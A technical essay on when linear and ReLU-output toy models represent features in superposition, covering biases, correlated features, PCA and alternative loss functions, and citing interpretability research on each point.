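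If the importances differ, the average has to compete with the most important features, and the best bias-free model then changes with p. Take two toy features with importances 1 and 0.5 and a single hidden dimension. With a bias, the best linear model stores the first feature and ignores the second at every p. Without a bias, the best encoder gives the second feature 0.45 times the weight of the first at p = 1, but only 0.0075 times at p = 0.01. (These figures are for separate encoder and decoder weights.)

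So the remark by Elhage and colleagues that the linear solution does not depend on sparsity holds only because their model has a bias. But the effect of sparsity in this example is the opposite of its effect in superposition. Here the two features overlap most when they are always active, and the overlap almost disappears as they become rare, whereas in a ReLU-output model rarity makes overlap worthwhile.

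The best linear model with m hidden dimensions and no bias does at least as well as the best one with a bias and m − 1 dimensions, and no better than the best one with a bias and m dimensions. This follows because the loss of the best linear model is the sum of the eigenvalues it drops, and the eigenvalues with and without centring interlace. Honeine (2014) proves in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* that each centred eigenvalue lies between the uncentred one of the same rank and the next one down. The same bounds hold when features have unequal importances, after multiplying each feature by √I_i. In the first experiment of Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features and five dimensions, a linear model without a bias would leave between 16.7% and 23.9% of the importance-weighted variance unexplained, depending on p.

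The difference also matters when checking the result numerically. People often compute principal components by applying a singular value decomposition to the data matrix. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, point out that this gives the right answer only if the data is centred first, a step that online tutorials often omit. They also prove that the first uncentred direction is close to the direction of the mean when the squared length of the mean vector is large compared with the gap between the largest and smallest centred eigenvalues. In the toy data with a shared p, that gap is zero, so any nonzero mean is enough. Someone who skipped centring could conclude that the best linear model mixes independent features, when the mixing comes only from their means.

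### The "confused feature" solution

A bias-free model may also explain a puzzling result about a ReLU-output model. Elhage and colleagues published comments by outside researchers alongside their paper, including one by Tom McGrath, then a research scientist at DeepMind. McGrath worked out the exact expected loss for two features in one hidden dimension, with a ReLU but without biases. For some settings, the best weights resembled the solutions in the paper, which either drop a feature or store the two as an antipodal pair. But when sparsity was low and both features were important, the best weights were nearly equal and had the same sign:

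W_1 ≈ W_2 ≈ 1/√2.

McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime because the hidden number then represents the sum of the two features, which isn't enough to determine which of them was active. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar with correlated features, but these features were independent. They replied that they had not realised this could be a solution without correlations.

The comment does not explain why the weights align, but the linear analysis suggests a reason. If both weights and both features are non-negative, every entry of W^T W x is non-negative, so the ReLU leaves the output unchanged and the model is exactly a bias-free linear one. With equal importances, the best such model uses the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix. For two toy features this is (1/√2, 1/√2), which matches the weights McGrath found. The weights would then result from the missing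 bias, with no contribution from the ReLU.

This also explains the restriction to low sparsity. With equal importances, the aligned weights have a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair W = (1, −1), which does use the ReLU, has a loss of p²/3. Dropping one feature and outputting zero for it has a loss of p/3.

| p | Aligned weights | Antipodal pair | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
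| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

The aligned weights have a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p is above 4/7 (about 0.57), or above about 0.58 if the pair can also adjust its length. McGrath reported that the transition between the two solutions appears to be discontinuous, which is consistent with this crossover because one of the weights has to change sign.

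The condition that both features be important also fits this explanation, because if one feature matters much less, the best bias-free linear model gives it less weight, and the weights are no longer nearly equal. If the linear model has a bias, storing a single feature and outputting the mean of the other has the same loss as the aligned weights, p/3 − p²/4, so the aligned weights have no advantage at any sparsity.

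## Correlated features: when a linear model does use overlapping directions

When features are correlated, overlapping directions can be strictly better for a linear model than perpendicular ones. Suppose exactly one of three features is active on every input, so that the only possible inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each occurs equally often. A linear model with two hidden dimensions can reconstruct all three features without error.

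To do this, it uses three directions 120° apart, each with squared length 2/3. Any two of them have a dot product of 2/3 × (−1/2) = −1/3, so W^T W has 2/3 on its diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else. The bias is 1/3 on every output. For the input (1, 0, 0), the outputs are

- 2/3 + 1/3 = 1,
- −1/3 + 1/3 = 0,
- −1/3 + 1/3 = 0.

The other two inputs work the same way. Each inactive output receives interference of −1/3, as it would with independent features. But here exactly one feature is active every time, so this interference is always the same and a constant can cancel it.

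Two dimensions are enough because the three features always add up to 1, so any two determine the third. The covariance matrix also shows this. Each feature has mean 1/3 and variance 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The product of two different features is always zero, so their covariance is −1/9. Each row, such as (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), is therefore minus the sum of the other two, and the matrix has rank 2.

With tied weights, this is the only W^T W that gives zero loss. A tied model that stores the first two features at right angles and drops the third has a loss of 2/9. An untied model doesn't need the overlap, because it can store x_1 and x_2 at right angles and have the decoder compute the third feature as 1 − x_1 − x_2.

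Elhage and colleagues describe the same triangle when they discuss ReLU-output models. It results from projecting three axes onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). They argue that when features are sparse and equally important, the fully dense vector (1, 1, 1) is the best one to leave out. The linear model in this example leaves out the same vector for a different reason. The sum of the features never changes, so the bias can supply it.

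### How much correlation can add

The R-squared values of a linear decoder with m hidden dimensions add up to at most the sum of the m largest eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix. If the features are standardised, each feature's R-squared is the variance the model explains for it, and the best linear model explains a total variance equal to that sum. If the features are also uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, so the limit is m. In the triangle, each pair of features has a correlation of −1/2 and the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the R-squared values add up to 3, the limit for two hidden dimensions.

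In a linear model, features that are never active together cannot always share dimensions the way they do in the triangle. Suppose there are 1,000 features and exactly one is active on every input, so that p = 0.001. The correlation between any two of them is only −1/999. The correlation matrix has 999 eigenvalues equal to 1000/999 and one equal to zero. With 500 hidden dimensions, the limit on the total R-squared is therefore 500.5, compared with 500 for uncorrelated features.

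A ReLU-output model can reconstruct the same 1,000 features perfectly from two dimensions. As in the pentagon with a negative bias, it spaces the directions evenly around a circle and uses the bias to push every output except the right one to zero or below. This solution would be awkward to train because the directions need a squared length of about 50,700.

The triangle's advantage also depends on one of the features always being active. Suppose instead that each of the three is active with probability p, that no two are ever active together, and that sometimes none is active. The triangle is still the best tied linear model with two dimensions.

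| p | Loss with the triangle | Loss with the third feature dropped | R-squared of each feature in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.741 |
| 0.01 | 0.00970 | 0.00990 | 0.673 |

Overlap helps the linear model less as these features become rarer, because their covariance, −p², shrinks faster than their variance. The triangle's loss is 22% lower than the right-angle model's at p = 0.1, but only 2% lower at p = 0.01. As p falls, the R-squared of each feature approaches 2/3, which is what three uncorrelated features would get from two dimensions.

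### Correlation and co-activation

Two features can be uncorrelated no matter how often they are active together. If each is active with probability p, they might always be active together, be active independently, or never be active together. If active values are +1 or −1 with independent, equally likely signs, the covariance is zero in all three cases, because the features' product is +1 as often as −1 when both are active and zero otherwise.

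| When the features are active | Probability that both are | Covariance with random signs | Covariance with values 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | p | 0 | p − p² |
| Independently | p² | 0 | 0 |
| Never together | 0 | 0 | −p² |

With random signs, the best linear model and its expected loss are therefore the same in all three cases. For example, when two such features share one hidden dimension equally, the squared error is 1/2 if one is active and 1 on average if both are, as before. If the features are never active together, the error is 1/2 on a fraction 2p of inputs. If they are always active together, the error averages 1 on a fraction p of inputs. The expected loss is p either way, the same as for independent features.

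If feature values can't be negative, joint activity affects their covariance. At p = 0.01, two features with values 0 or 1 have a correlation of 1 if they are always active together and about −0.01 if they never are. For rare features, a linear model can thus gain a lot from co-occurrence but almost nothing from mutual exclusion. This is the reverse of what intuition about superposition suggests, since mutually exclusive features could share a direction without interfering with each other.

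Real data contain dependencies that covariance misses. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2015) explains that the components ICA finds in natural images are often not independent, because their squares can be correlated even though the components are not, which the paper calls an energy correlation. In the example with random signs, the squares have covariance p − p² if the features are always active together and −p² if they never are, so the covariance of the squares distinguishes cases that the features' own covariance does not.

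Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, measured such a dependence in 100,000 patches of natural images. They applied pairs of oriented filters at neighbouring positions and found that the variance of one filter's output depended on the magnitude of the other's. For filters arranged along a common line, the outputs were also linearly correlated, because edges and contours tend to continue. In their model, each output is a Gaussian variable multiplied by a positive number, roughly the local contrast, that several filters share. High contrast makes all the outputs large at once. If the Gaussian variables are uncorrelated, so are the outputs, and a linear autoencoder trained on them gains nothing from the shared contrast.

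Features may also be correlated even when their ICA estimates are not, because ICA usually removes linear correlations. In a simulation by Sasaki and colleagues, two sources had a correlation of 0.499, but the components that ICA recovered had a correlation of 0.01. Their own method, which allows correlated components, gave 0.472.

### Pairs that switch on together

Elhage and colleagues studied correlated features in ReLU-output models. One experiment used six features in three pairs. The two features in each pair always switched on together, but at unrelated strengths. When the features were very sparse, the model arranged all six in a hexagon, with paired features side by side. As the features became denser, those in each pair moved closer together until the model represented only their sum, which is the pair's first principal component, and lost their difference. When the features were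 very dense, the solution was equivalent to PCA.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition and PCA are to some extent alternative strategies, with sparsity favouring superposition and correlation favouring PCA. When there was room, their models stored correlated features at right angles. With less room, the models placed these features close together, so that the interference was positive, and with still less room they merged them. Anticorrelated features tended to interfere with each other, negatively where possible.

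On the same six features, a linear model merges the pairs at every sparsity, including the very sparse regime where the ReLU-output model keeps them apart. For a pair with features a and b, the variance along the sum (a + b)/√2 is 7p/12 − p²/2, and along the difference (a − b)/√2 it is p/12. The first is 7 − 6p times the second, so the sum has the larger variance for every p below 1, and a linear model with up to three hidden dimensions stores only sums.

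Merging each pair makes its two directions overlap completely, which lowers the loss. With two hidden dimensions and p = 0.1, the best linear model has a loss of 0.078, compared with 0.123 for a tied model that stores two of the six features at right angles. One way to reach the lower loss is to place the three pairs 120° apart.

When p = 1, both features are always active, and since their strengths are unrelated, they are independent. Their sum and difference then have the same variance, so merging them gives the linear model no advantage. The correlation in this data set comes entirely from the features switching on and off together, so it is zero at p = 1, about 0.73 at p = 0.1 and close to 0.75 for very rare features.

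With three hidden dimensions, one for each pair, the R-squared of every feature is half of 1 plus the correlation:

| p | Correlation within a pair | R-squared of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.865 |
| 0.01 | 0.748 | 0.874 |

Here, making features rarer does improve a linear model's reconstruction of features with overlapping directions, because it changes the covariance matrix. Pairs of Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.73 would give the same R-squared of 0.865, even though they are never zero.

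A ReLU-output model can also learn the linear solution partway through training. Elhage and colleagues trained such a model, with three hidden dimensions, on two sets of three correlated features. It first learned a linear PCA solution and later moved to a better nonlinear one. The final arrangement was often an octahedron, with features from different sets in antipodal pairs.

### Interference that reinforces the signal

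Prieto and colleagues argue that the usual view of interference, as noise a model must keep small or filter out, is incomplete when features are correlated. They distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover the features, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder can.

Their argument starts from the split of the reconstruction into signal and interference. With centred features and tied weights, x'_i is |W_i|² x_i plus the interference. It is also x_i minus the error e_i. Therefore

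interference on feature i = (1 − |W_i|²) x_i − e_i.

This is only algebra and holds for any tied linear model, but it becomes informative when the error is small. If the rank of the covariance matrix is at most m, the best linear model makes no error, and the interference is exactly the part of x_i that the signal term leaves out.

In the triangle, for example, subtracting the means of 1/3 turns the input (1, 0, 0) into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The signal term for the first feature is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Each of the other two features adds (−1/3) × (−1/3) = 1/9. The total is 6/9, the correct value of 2/3, and a third of it comes from interference. The interference is positive because the dot products and the other features' deviations from their means are both negative.

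When features are uncorrelated, the interference on a feature is a weighted sum of variables uncorrelated with it, so on average it cannot supply any of the missing signal. In the shrunken pentagon from the discussion of equal features, the signal term reproduces only 0.4 of each feature, and the interference adds error instead of making up the other 0.6.

To compare linear and nonlinear models on correlated data, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve features that behave like the months of the year. For each input, they choose a month, convert it to an angle θ and add a little noise. Feature k is then 1 with a probability whose log-odds are

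β cos(θ − 2πk/12) + b,

and 0 otherwise. Features near the chosen month are likely to be active and those on the opposite side of the year are not. The paper describes this data as keeping the sparsity of real text, but that depends on the settings. With the defaults it lists, β = 5 and b = −2, each feature is active on about 36% of inputs.

They trained tied autoencoders of different widths, with and without a ReLU at the end. The linear model always learned the top m principal components, so with a small m all twelve directions lay around a circle in the order of the months. The ReLU-output model learned the same kind of circle below six hidden dimensions. From six to ten dimensions it used antipodal pairs instead, with the ReLU removing the negative interference within each pair. With twelve dimensions, all the features fit at right angles, and the circle disappeared. When features had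 figure-of-eight or spherical correlations, the two models similarly agreed at two and three dimensions and diverged at larger widths.

The circle example has overlapping directions, but superposition also requires that the features be recoverable. At the default settings, the two largest principal components explain about 65% of the variance, so a linear model with two dimensions has an R-squared of about 0.65 on each feature. Twelve uncorrelated features would average only 0.17, but 0.65 is still far below the 0.9 that one might require for recovery. The data have rank greater than 2 because, given the angle, each feature is drawn independently at random.

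### Words in Wikipedia articles

The largest experiment by Prieto and colleagues uses correlations from real text. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each input combines 20 lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for every word that occurs in them and a 0 for every word that does not. This gave about 1.6 million training inputs. The main model is the ReLU-output autoencoder.

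With 200 hidden dimensions, the words' directions clustered by meaning, into groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and PCA applied directly to the month features also gave a circle. In the text, January occurs more often with February and December than with August.

To test whether the months were in linear superposition, Prieto and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the model's hidden layer. The decoder reached an R-squared of 0.98 for the months, and no two month directions were at right angles, which meets their definition. This does not show that the overlap saved space, because twelve features could easily fit at right angles in 1,000 dimensions. However, the months had to share those dimensions with thousands of other words.

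A count over the whole vocabulary is more informative about capacity. In a model with 800 dimensions, and with a lenient threshold of 0.5 for R-squared, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. A linear decoder therefore recovered fewer words than the model had dimensions. Only with the nonlinear decoder did the number of recovered words, about 4,600, exceed the number of dimensions. (This is the hidden layer of a model trained with a ReLU. A linear autoencoder would have used its dimensions differently.)

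The two mechanisms can also work together on a single word. "Beatles" had an R-squared above 0.5 on validation data, but the model barely reconstructed it when it was the only active word in the input. Related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, supplied most of the evidence. On 81% of the validation inputs that contained "Beatles", the other words brought the reconstruction closer to 1. When such words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. A linear model could use the same evidence but could not remove what remained of the false positives.

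Weight decay made the clusters return at larger widths. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights each solution needs. If a model filters interference with a ReLU, each feature it stores needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. For a projection onto m principal components, they add up to m. With 10,000 words, the total is therefore about 10,000 if the model stores them all by filtering, but 200 if it projects them onto 200 components. A penalty on squared weights favours the projection, as long as the data are close enough to low rank for the projection to reconstruct them well.

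Prieto and colleagues also varied the amount of text in each input. With more text, more words were active per input, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce a larger share of the ReLU model's output. In this experiment, the model became more linear as its inputs became less sparse.

Meaningful geometry is not evidence that a model can recover the features. Words with an R-squared below 0.3 still clustered by meaning, because the model had placed them along directions shared with related words without storing much about each one. A circle can also form without correlations, as it does in networks trained on modular addition, where no two numbers are correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues attribute this circle to the network representing sines and cosines that it needs for the calculation.

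### Is PCA a form of superposition?

Elhage and colleagues describe the linear model as "a well understood baseline which does not exhibit superposition", while Prieto and colleagues write that "PCA can be viewed as a form of superposition". Much of the apparent contradiction comes from a difference in the data. Elhage and colleagues trained their linear model on independent features, for which the best solution, apart from ties, stores the top m features at right angles. Prieto and colleagues consider correlated features.

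Elhage and colleagues claim that it is never worthwhile for a linear model to represent more features than it has dimensions, but this needs qualifying when features are correlated. The triangle is a counterexample, since the model represents three features in two dimensions and has a lower loss than any tied model with right angles. Their argument assumes a loss with only two terms, feature benefit and interference, which holds for uncorrelated features. Correlations add terms that can be negative.

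The remaining difference is about what to call a feature. Two new variables, (2x_1 − x_2 − x_3)/√6 and (x_2 − x_3)/√2, describe the triangle without overlap. They are uncorrelated, and the model stores them at right angles. Any linear model trained by PCA can be described this way, because the principal components are uncorrelated with each other. Elhage and colleagues lean towards this description when they treat the sum of a correlated pair as a single sparse variable. Prieto and colleagues keep the original words as the features, so the features have overlapping directions.

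Both descriptions are valid, but the choice between them affects how one judges a method for finding features. Shi and colleagues note that merging correlated properties may count as a failure for a method that looks for a separate direction for each property. A direction that mostly represents winter isn't good enough for someone who wants to know whether a text mentions January, even if it keeps the reconstruction loss low.

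Under either description, a linear decoder can exactly recover more than m features only if some of them are redundant. If it recovers k features without error, their covariance matrix has rank at most m. When k is larger than m, at least one feature is therefore a linear combination of the others plus a constant. In the triangle, for example, x_3 = 1 − x_1 − x_2. Non-linear superposition doesn't require this redundancy, so it can store many independent features.

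The two views also agree about sparsity, because correlated features change the covariance matrix without making anything else about the distribution relevant. Three data sets with the triangle's covariance matrix illustrate this:

- Exactly one feature is active on every input, with strength 1.
- The features are Gaussian with mean 1/3 and always add up to 1, so all three are active on essentially every input.
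- All three features are zero on 99% of inputs. On the rest, one of them, chosen at random, is 20/3 and the other two are −10/3.

The features are never active together in the first data set and only active together in the third, but the best tied linear model has the same W^T W in all three cases, with directions 120° apart and zero loss. Only the bias differs. It is 1/3 on each output for the first two data sets and zero for the third, where the means are zero.

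## Other ways of scoring a linear model

The covariance result holds for squared error, but most other scoring rules depend on more of the distribution than its covariance. With those rules, sparsity can affect the best linear model, and overlap can be worthwhile even without a nonlinearity in the network.

### Other powers of the error

Take again two rare, independent features that share one hidden dimension, h = x_1 + x_2, with h/2 as the output for both. When only one of them is active, with a value of +a or −a, both outputs are wrong by a/2. If the loss raises each error to the power q and adds them up, such an input costs 2(a/2)^q, and a share of about 2p of inputs are of this kind. A model that stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second makes a single error of size a on a share p of inputs. The ratio of the two losses is about

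(2p × 2(a/2)^q) / (p × a^q) = 2^(2−q).

Sharing replaces each large error from dropping a feature with four errors of half the size. The two have equal loss under squared error (q = 2). Sharing has twice the loss under absolute error (q = 1) and a quarter of the loss under fourth-power error (q = 4).

The exact ratios for the three distributions with mean 0 and variance 1 used earlier are:

| Distribution of each feature | Absolute error | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
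|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.41 | 1 | 0.50 |
| +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 with probability 0.99, else ±10 | 1.99 | 1 | 0.26 |

The covariance matrix is the same in every row, so the differences in the outer columns come from other properties of the distributions. Under fourth-power error, the loss is (κ + 3)/4 for sharing and κ for dropping, where κ is the kurtosis. Absolute error depends on the whole shape of the distribution.

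Fourth-power error favors sharing even for Gaussian features, which are essentially never zero. Overlap in a model trained on this error therefore doesn't by itself show that sparsity has helped. Sparsity increases the advantage of sharing from a factor of 2 for Gaussian features to almost 4.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, applies when exactly one feature is active. It exponentiates the outputs and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the active feature's probability, so it depends only on the differences between outputs.

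A linear model with tied weights can represent five features as directions that form a regular pentagon, each with a squared length of 10. If one feature is active with strength 1, the outputs are 10 for that feature, 3.1 for its two neighbors and −8.1 for the other two. The active feature gets a probability of 99.8%, and the cross-entropy is 0.002. The squared error of these outputs is 231, compared with 1 for outputting all zeros. Lengthening the directions brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, and this works for any number of evenly spaced directions in the plane.

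Classifiers with more classes than dimensions appear to use such arrangements. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, found that trained networks arrange classes so that the smallest margin between any one class and the rest is as large as possible. They also proved this for a simplified model, under conditions on the number of classes and dimensions.

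### The case against squared error

Linda and Phil argue in a LessWrong post that squared error is an unusually bad choice for toy models of superposition. Linda trained networks to represent more small circuits than they had neurons, with noise added to the inputs. She expected a compromise between using few neurons per circuit, which lets less noise through, and using many, which helps tell the circuits apart. Instead, the networks used almost as few neurons per circuit as they could.

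The post claims that a network trained with squared error "is not incentivized" to encode features in superposition, which is weaker than saying that squared error prevents superposition. Linda and Phil note that squared error does not always discourage superposition, and that a random starting point may produce something similar to it. But if anything else in the experiment favors separate directions, the network will probably end up with them. They recommend cross-entropy where it applies and fourth-power error elsewhere.

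Their calculations assume that exactly z of the n features are active, each with value 1, and that a linear readout without a bias reconstructs the features from m neurons. For z = 1, they find the same loss whether the model drops n − m features, gives groups of features identical directions, or (in two small cases) spreads the directions as far apart as possible. The loss is 1/3 with three features and two neurons, and 1/4 with four features and three neurons. They suspect, but do not prove, that every encoding that uses all the neurons would do equally well with the best readout.

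With one active feature, the second-moment matrix is the identity divided by n. The best readout for any encoder of rank m makes M a projection of rank m, so the covariance argument proves that the loss is (n − m)/n regardless of the encoder's directions. Adding a bias lowers the loss to (n − 1 − m)/n, exactly as much as adding one more dimension would. This hardly matters in a large model, but with three features in two dimensions it reduces the loss from 1/3 to zero, as in the triangle example.

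Linda and Phil also trained linear autoencoders with three to five features in two dimensions. With z = 1, squared error gave no consistent pattern, and directions often nearly overlapped. Fourth-power error and cross-entropy gave regular arrangements. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction, did worse. With four or five features, the models stored two roughly at right angles and dropped the others. So changing the loss is not enough by itself, and by the calculation above, absolute error should make matters worse.

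### Why a ReLU before the readout does not help

In the post, Linda and Phil allow any function to compute the hidden numbers, but their readout is linear. The models of Elhage and colleagues apply a ReLU to the output, and they did learn superposition with squared error. This difference in where the nonlinearity is applied explains the apparent conflict between the two results.

Under squared error, a nonlinear encoder has no advantage over a linear one if the readout is linear. However the network computes h, the outputs V^T h + b lie in a flat space of at most m dimensions. The point in that space closest to x is the orthogonal projection of x, which is a linear function of x plus a constant. A linear encoder can compute this projection, so no other encoder has a lower loss. Fixed importances only rescale the axes, so the same argument holds with them. The covariance result therefore also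 applies to deep nonlinear networks if everything after the narrow layer is linear.

In a ReLU-output model, the ReLU comes after the linear readout, so we can treat it as part of the model or as part of the scoring. If we treat it as part of the scoring, the model is linear, and the scoring rule does not penalize a negative output when the feature is absent. That rule is not squared error, so the covariance result does not apply to it.

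In a toy problem called "compressed computation", a network with 50 ReLU neurons and a linear readout has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. In an early version, the network did better than one that computes 50 of the ReLUs and ignores the rest, so it appeared to use superposition. Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), traced the gain to an unintended matrix that mixed the inputs into the targets. The gain disappeared when they removed the matrix. This fits the covariance result, since mixing makes the targets correlated and a linear readout can exploit correlations.

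In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a version without the mixing. Each input was nonzero with probability 0.02, and nonzero values were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the others. By the projection argument, no network of this shape can have a squared error more than 0.75% lower than this solution's.

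With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the network instead learned all 100 features about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the spread of the error as its standard deviation across features divided by its mean. The spread was between 0.028 and 0.046 for these exponents, and 0.999 for squared error. A network that reconstructed half the features perfectly and had equal errors on the other half would have a spread of 1. The change just above 2 agrees with the ratio 2^(2−q). They explain it similarly, saying that higher powers penalize large errors more.

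The network trained on the fourth-power loss gave each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 codes. It also made every active output too small, which reduces the interference on inactive features. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than the loss of a solution that ignores half the features.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a similar difference in 400 small networks. They asked how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to detect with a linear readout and a threshold. After training with squared error, at least one feature was undetectable even when it was the only one active. After training with fourth-power error, all features could be detected with up to about four active in the narrowest networks and about ten in the widest, which had 400 neurons.

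### Scoring only the target feature

Roe and Goldstein's *Alternative models of superposition* keeps the squared error but applies it to only one output per input. The model has 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each training input has one target feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every other feature is present with probability p, at a strength between 0 and 0.1. The loss is (x'_t − x_t)², where t is the target, so the other 99 outputs do not affect it.

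After training, they activated one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the largest. In the run they show, with p = 0.95, this was true for 31 of the 100 features. They write that getting more than 50 is fairly easy at p = 0.

The sparsity of the displayed run is not entirely clear. By the post's definition, p = 0.95 means about 94 of the 99 other features are present on each input, so the data are dense. But the post also gives a "more than 99%" chance that at least one other feature is present at this setting. That figure fits a presence probability of 0.05, which gives 99.4%. With 0.95, the chance that no other feature is present would be about 1 in 10^129. The run may therefore have had about five other features per input instead of 94.

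The explanation for the result is the same either way. The scoring gives the target's error a weight of 1 and every other error a weight of 0, so the weights depend on the input. The loss then depends on the means and covariances of the features *given* which one is the target. If the bias is the best one, the expected loss when feature t is the target is

(1 − M_tt)²/12 + u Σ_{j≠t} M_tj²,

where 1/12 is the variance of the target's strength and u is the variance of each other feature. For independent features with a shared p, the ordinary loss gives the signal and interference terms the same factor v. Here u is only 0.00091 if the others are present with probability 0.95, and 0.00016 if the probability is 0.05. Interference therefore counts about 90 or 520 times less than an error in the signal.

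This makes it worthwhile to store every feature. If each feature is the target equally often, storing two features at right angles and dropping the other 98 gives an average loss of 0.082. Storing all 100 as evenly spaced vectors of the best length reduces the loss to 0.029 when each feature is present with probability 0.95, and to 0.007 when that probability is 0.05.

However, a model can have a low loss without being able to tell the features apart. At p = 0, a model with one hidden dimension and 100 identical directions has zero loss, because it outputs the target's strength everywhere and the loss counts only the output where this is correct. Even at higher p, 50 copies of one axis and 50 copies of another have exactly the same loss as 100 evenly spaced directions. Borobia and colleagues use a similar code of repeated axes to show that average interference can be as low as possible even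 when some features are indistinguishable. The variety of directions in the experiment therefore probably came from the random initialization.

The count of 31 is also sensitive to small differences in length. Evenly spaced directions are 3.6° apart, so a neighbor's output is 99.8% as large as the correct one. Ignoring the biases, a neighbor only has to be 0.2% longer to produce the larger output.

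Commenters on the post objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task much easier. One argued that a network must read features off with little interference as well as store them, so the result does not apply to superposition. Another pointed out that the original claim about linear models concerned reconstruction loss, which would be poor here because neighboring features would also appear active. That loss is indeed high at p = 0, where evenly spaced directions of length 1 produce 49 times as much squared error, summed over all outputs, as a model that always outputs zero.

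Roe and Goldstein largely accept the point. They write in their post that the loss contains an implied selection that "serves as a covert non-linearity", and one of them agrees in the comments that selecting the target makes the experiment work. They defend the setting as realistic because a real network might have an effective way of handling interference, and because cross-entropy also uses only the target's probability. The second comparison is only partly right, because that probability depends on all the other outputs, so cross-entropy would be high if every direction were identical.

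### Asking only whether a feature is present

For many purposes, it is enough to know whether a feature is present. One can apply a threshold to a linear readout and count how often the answer is wrong. By this standard, a linear readout can detect many more features than there are dimensions if the features are sparse.

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden dimensions and 10,000 independent features with values 0 or 1, each active with probability p = 0.001. Each feature i has a random direction W_i of length 1, and its reading is W_i · h. An active feature contributes 1 to its own reading. The dot product of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. On average ten features are active, so the interference on any reading has a standard deviation of about √(10/1000) = 0.1. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution for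 Gaussian random directions, which has the same scale, √(k/m) for k active features and m hidden dimensions.

A threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1. With exactly ten active features, all 10,000 answers are correct on about 99.7% of inputs. The number of active features varies, and most errors occur on inputs with 15 or more. The average is still only about 0.06 wrong answers per input.

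The R-squared values still add up to at most 1,000, so the average over 10,000 features cannot exceed 0.1 with any linear decoder. The raw readings do far worse. On a typical input, always outputting zero gives a squared error of 10, one for each active feature. The raw readings are about right for those ten features, but interference adds a squared error of about 0.01 on each of the 10,000 outputs, for a total of about 100. Their R-squared is therefore about −9.

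The best linear decoder shrinks every reading about tenfold. An active feature then gives a reading of about 0.1, with interference of about 0.01. This reduces the squared error but leaves the ratio of signal to interference almost unchanged, so a threshold of 0.05 would work about as well as 0.5 did. Setting each reading to 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 otherwise raises the R-squared to about 0.99. The threshold is a nonlinearity, and it removes small interference just as a ReLU with a negative bias does.

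The two measures respond very differently to sparsity:

| p | Active features, on average | Typical interference | Wrong answers per input | Highest average R-squared of a linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.03 | almost none | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.32 | about 570 | 0.1 |

The intuition that rare features can share dimensions is therefore correct for a linear readout followed by a threshold, but not for squared error.

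### Guarantees for every input

A stricter standard requires the readout to work on every input with at most k active features, however unlikely. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions this takes. In their setting, feature values lie between −1 and 1, and a linear readout must reconstruct every feature to within ε. The encoder and the readout may use different directions.

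For a fixed ε, a width m of order k² log n is provably enough. The construction gives each feature a random direction of length 1 and reads the feature along that direction. If the dot product of every pair of directions has an absolute value below ε/k, then k active features add at most ε of interference. Random directions meet this condition once m is about 4(k/ε)² log n, where log is the natural logarithm.

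For k = 10 and ε = 0.5, this is about 14,700 dimensions for 10,000 features, which is useless because each feature could have its own dimension. But the width grows only logarithmically with n, so a million features need about 22,000 dimensions and a billion need about 33,000.

Garg and colleagues also prove that, when k is small enough compared with n, every linear readout needs a width of at least order

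(k²/log k) log(n/k).

The proof uses the fact that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have sizable entries elsewhere. If m is too small, some feature receives interference larger than ε/k from at least 2k others. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so activating k of those features together pushes the error above ε.

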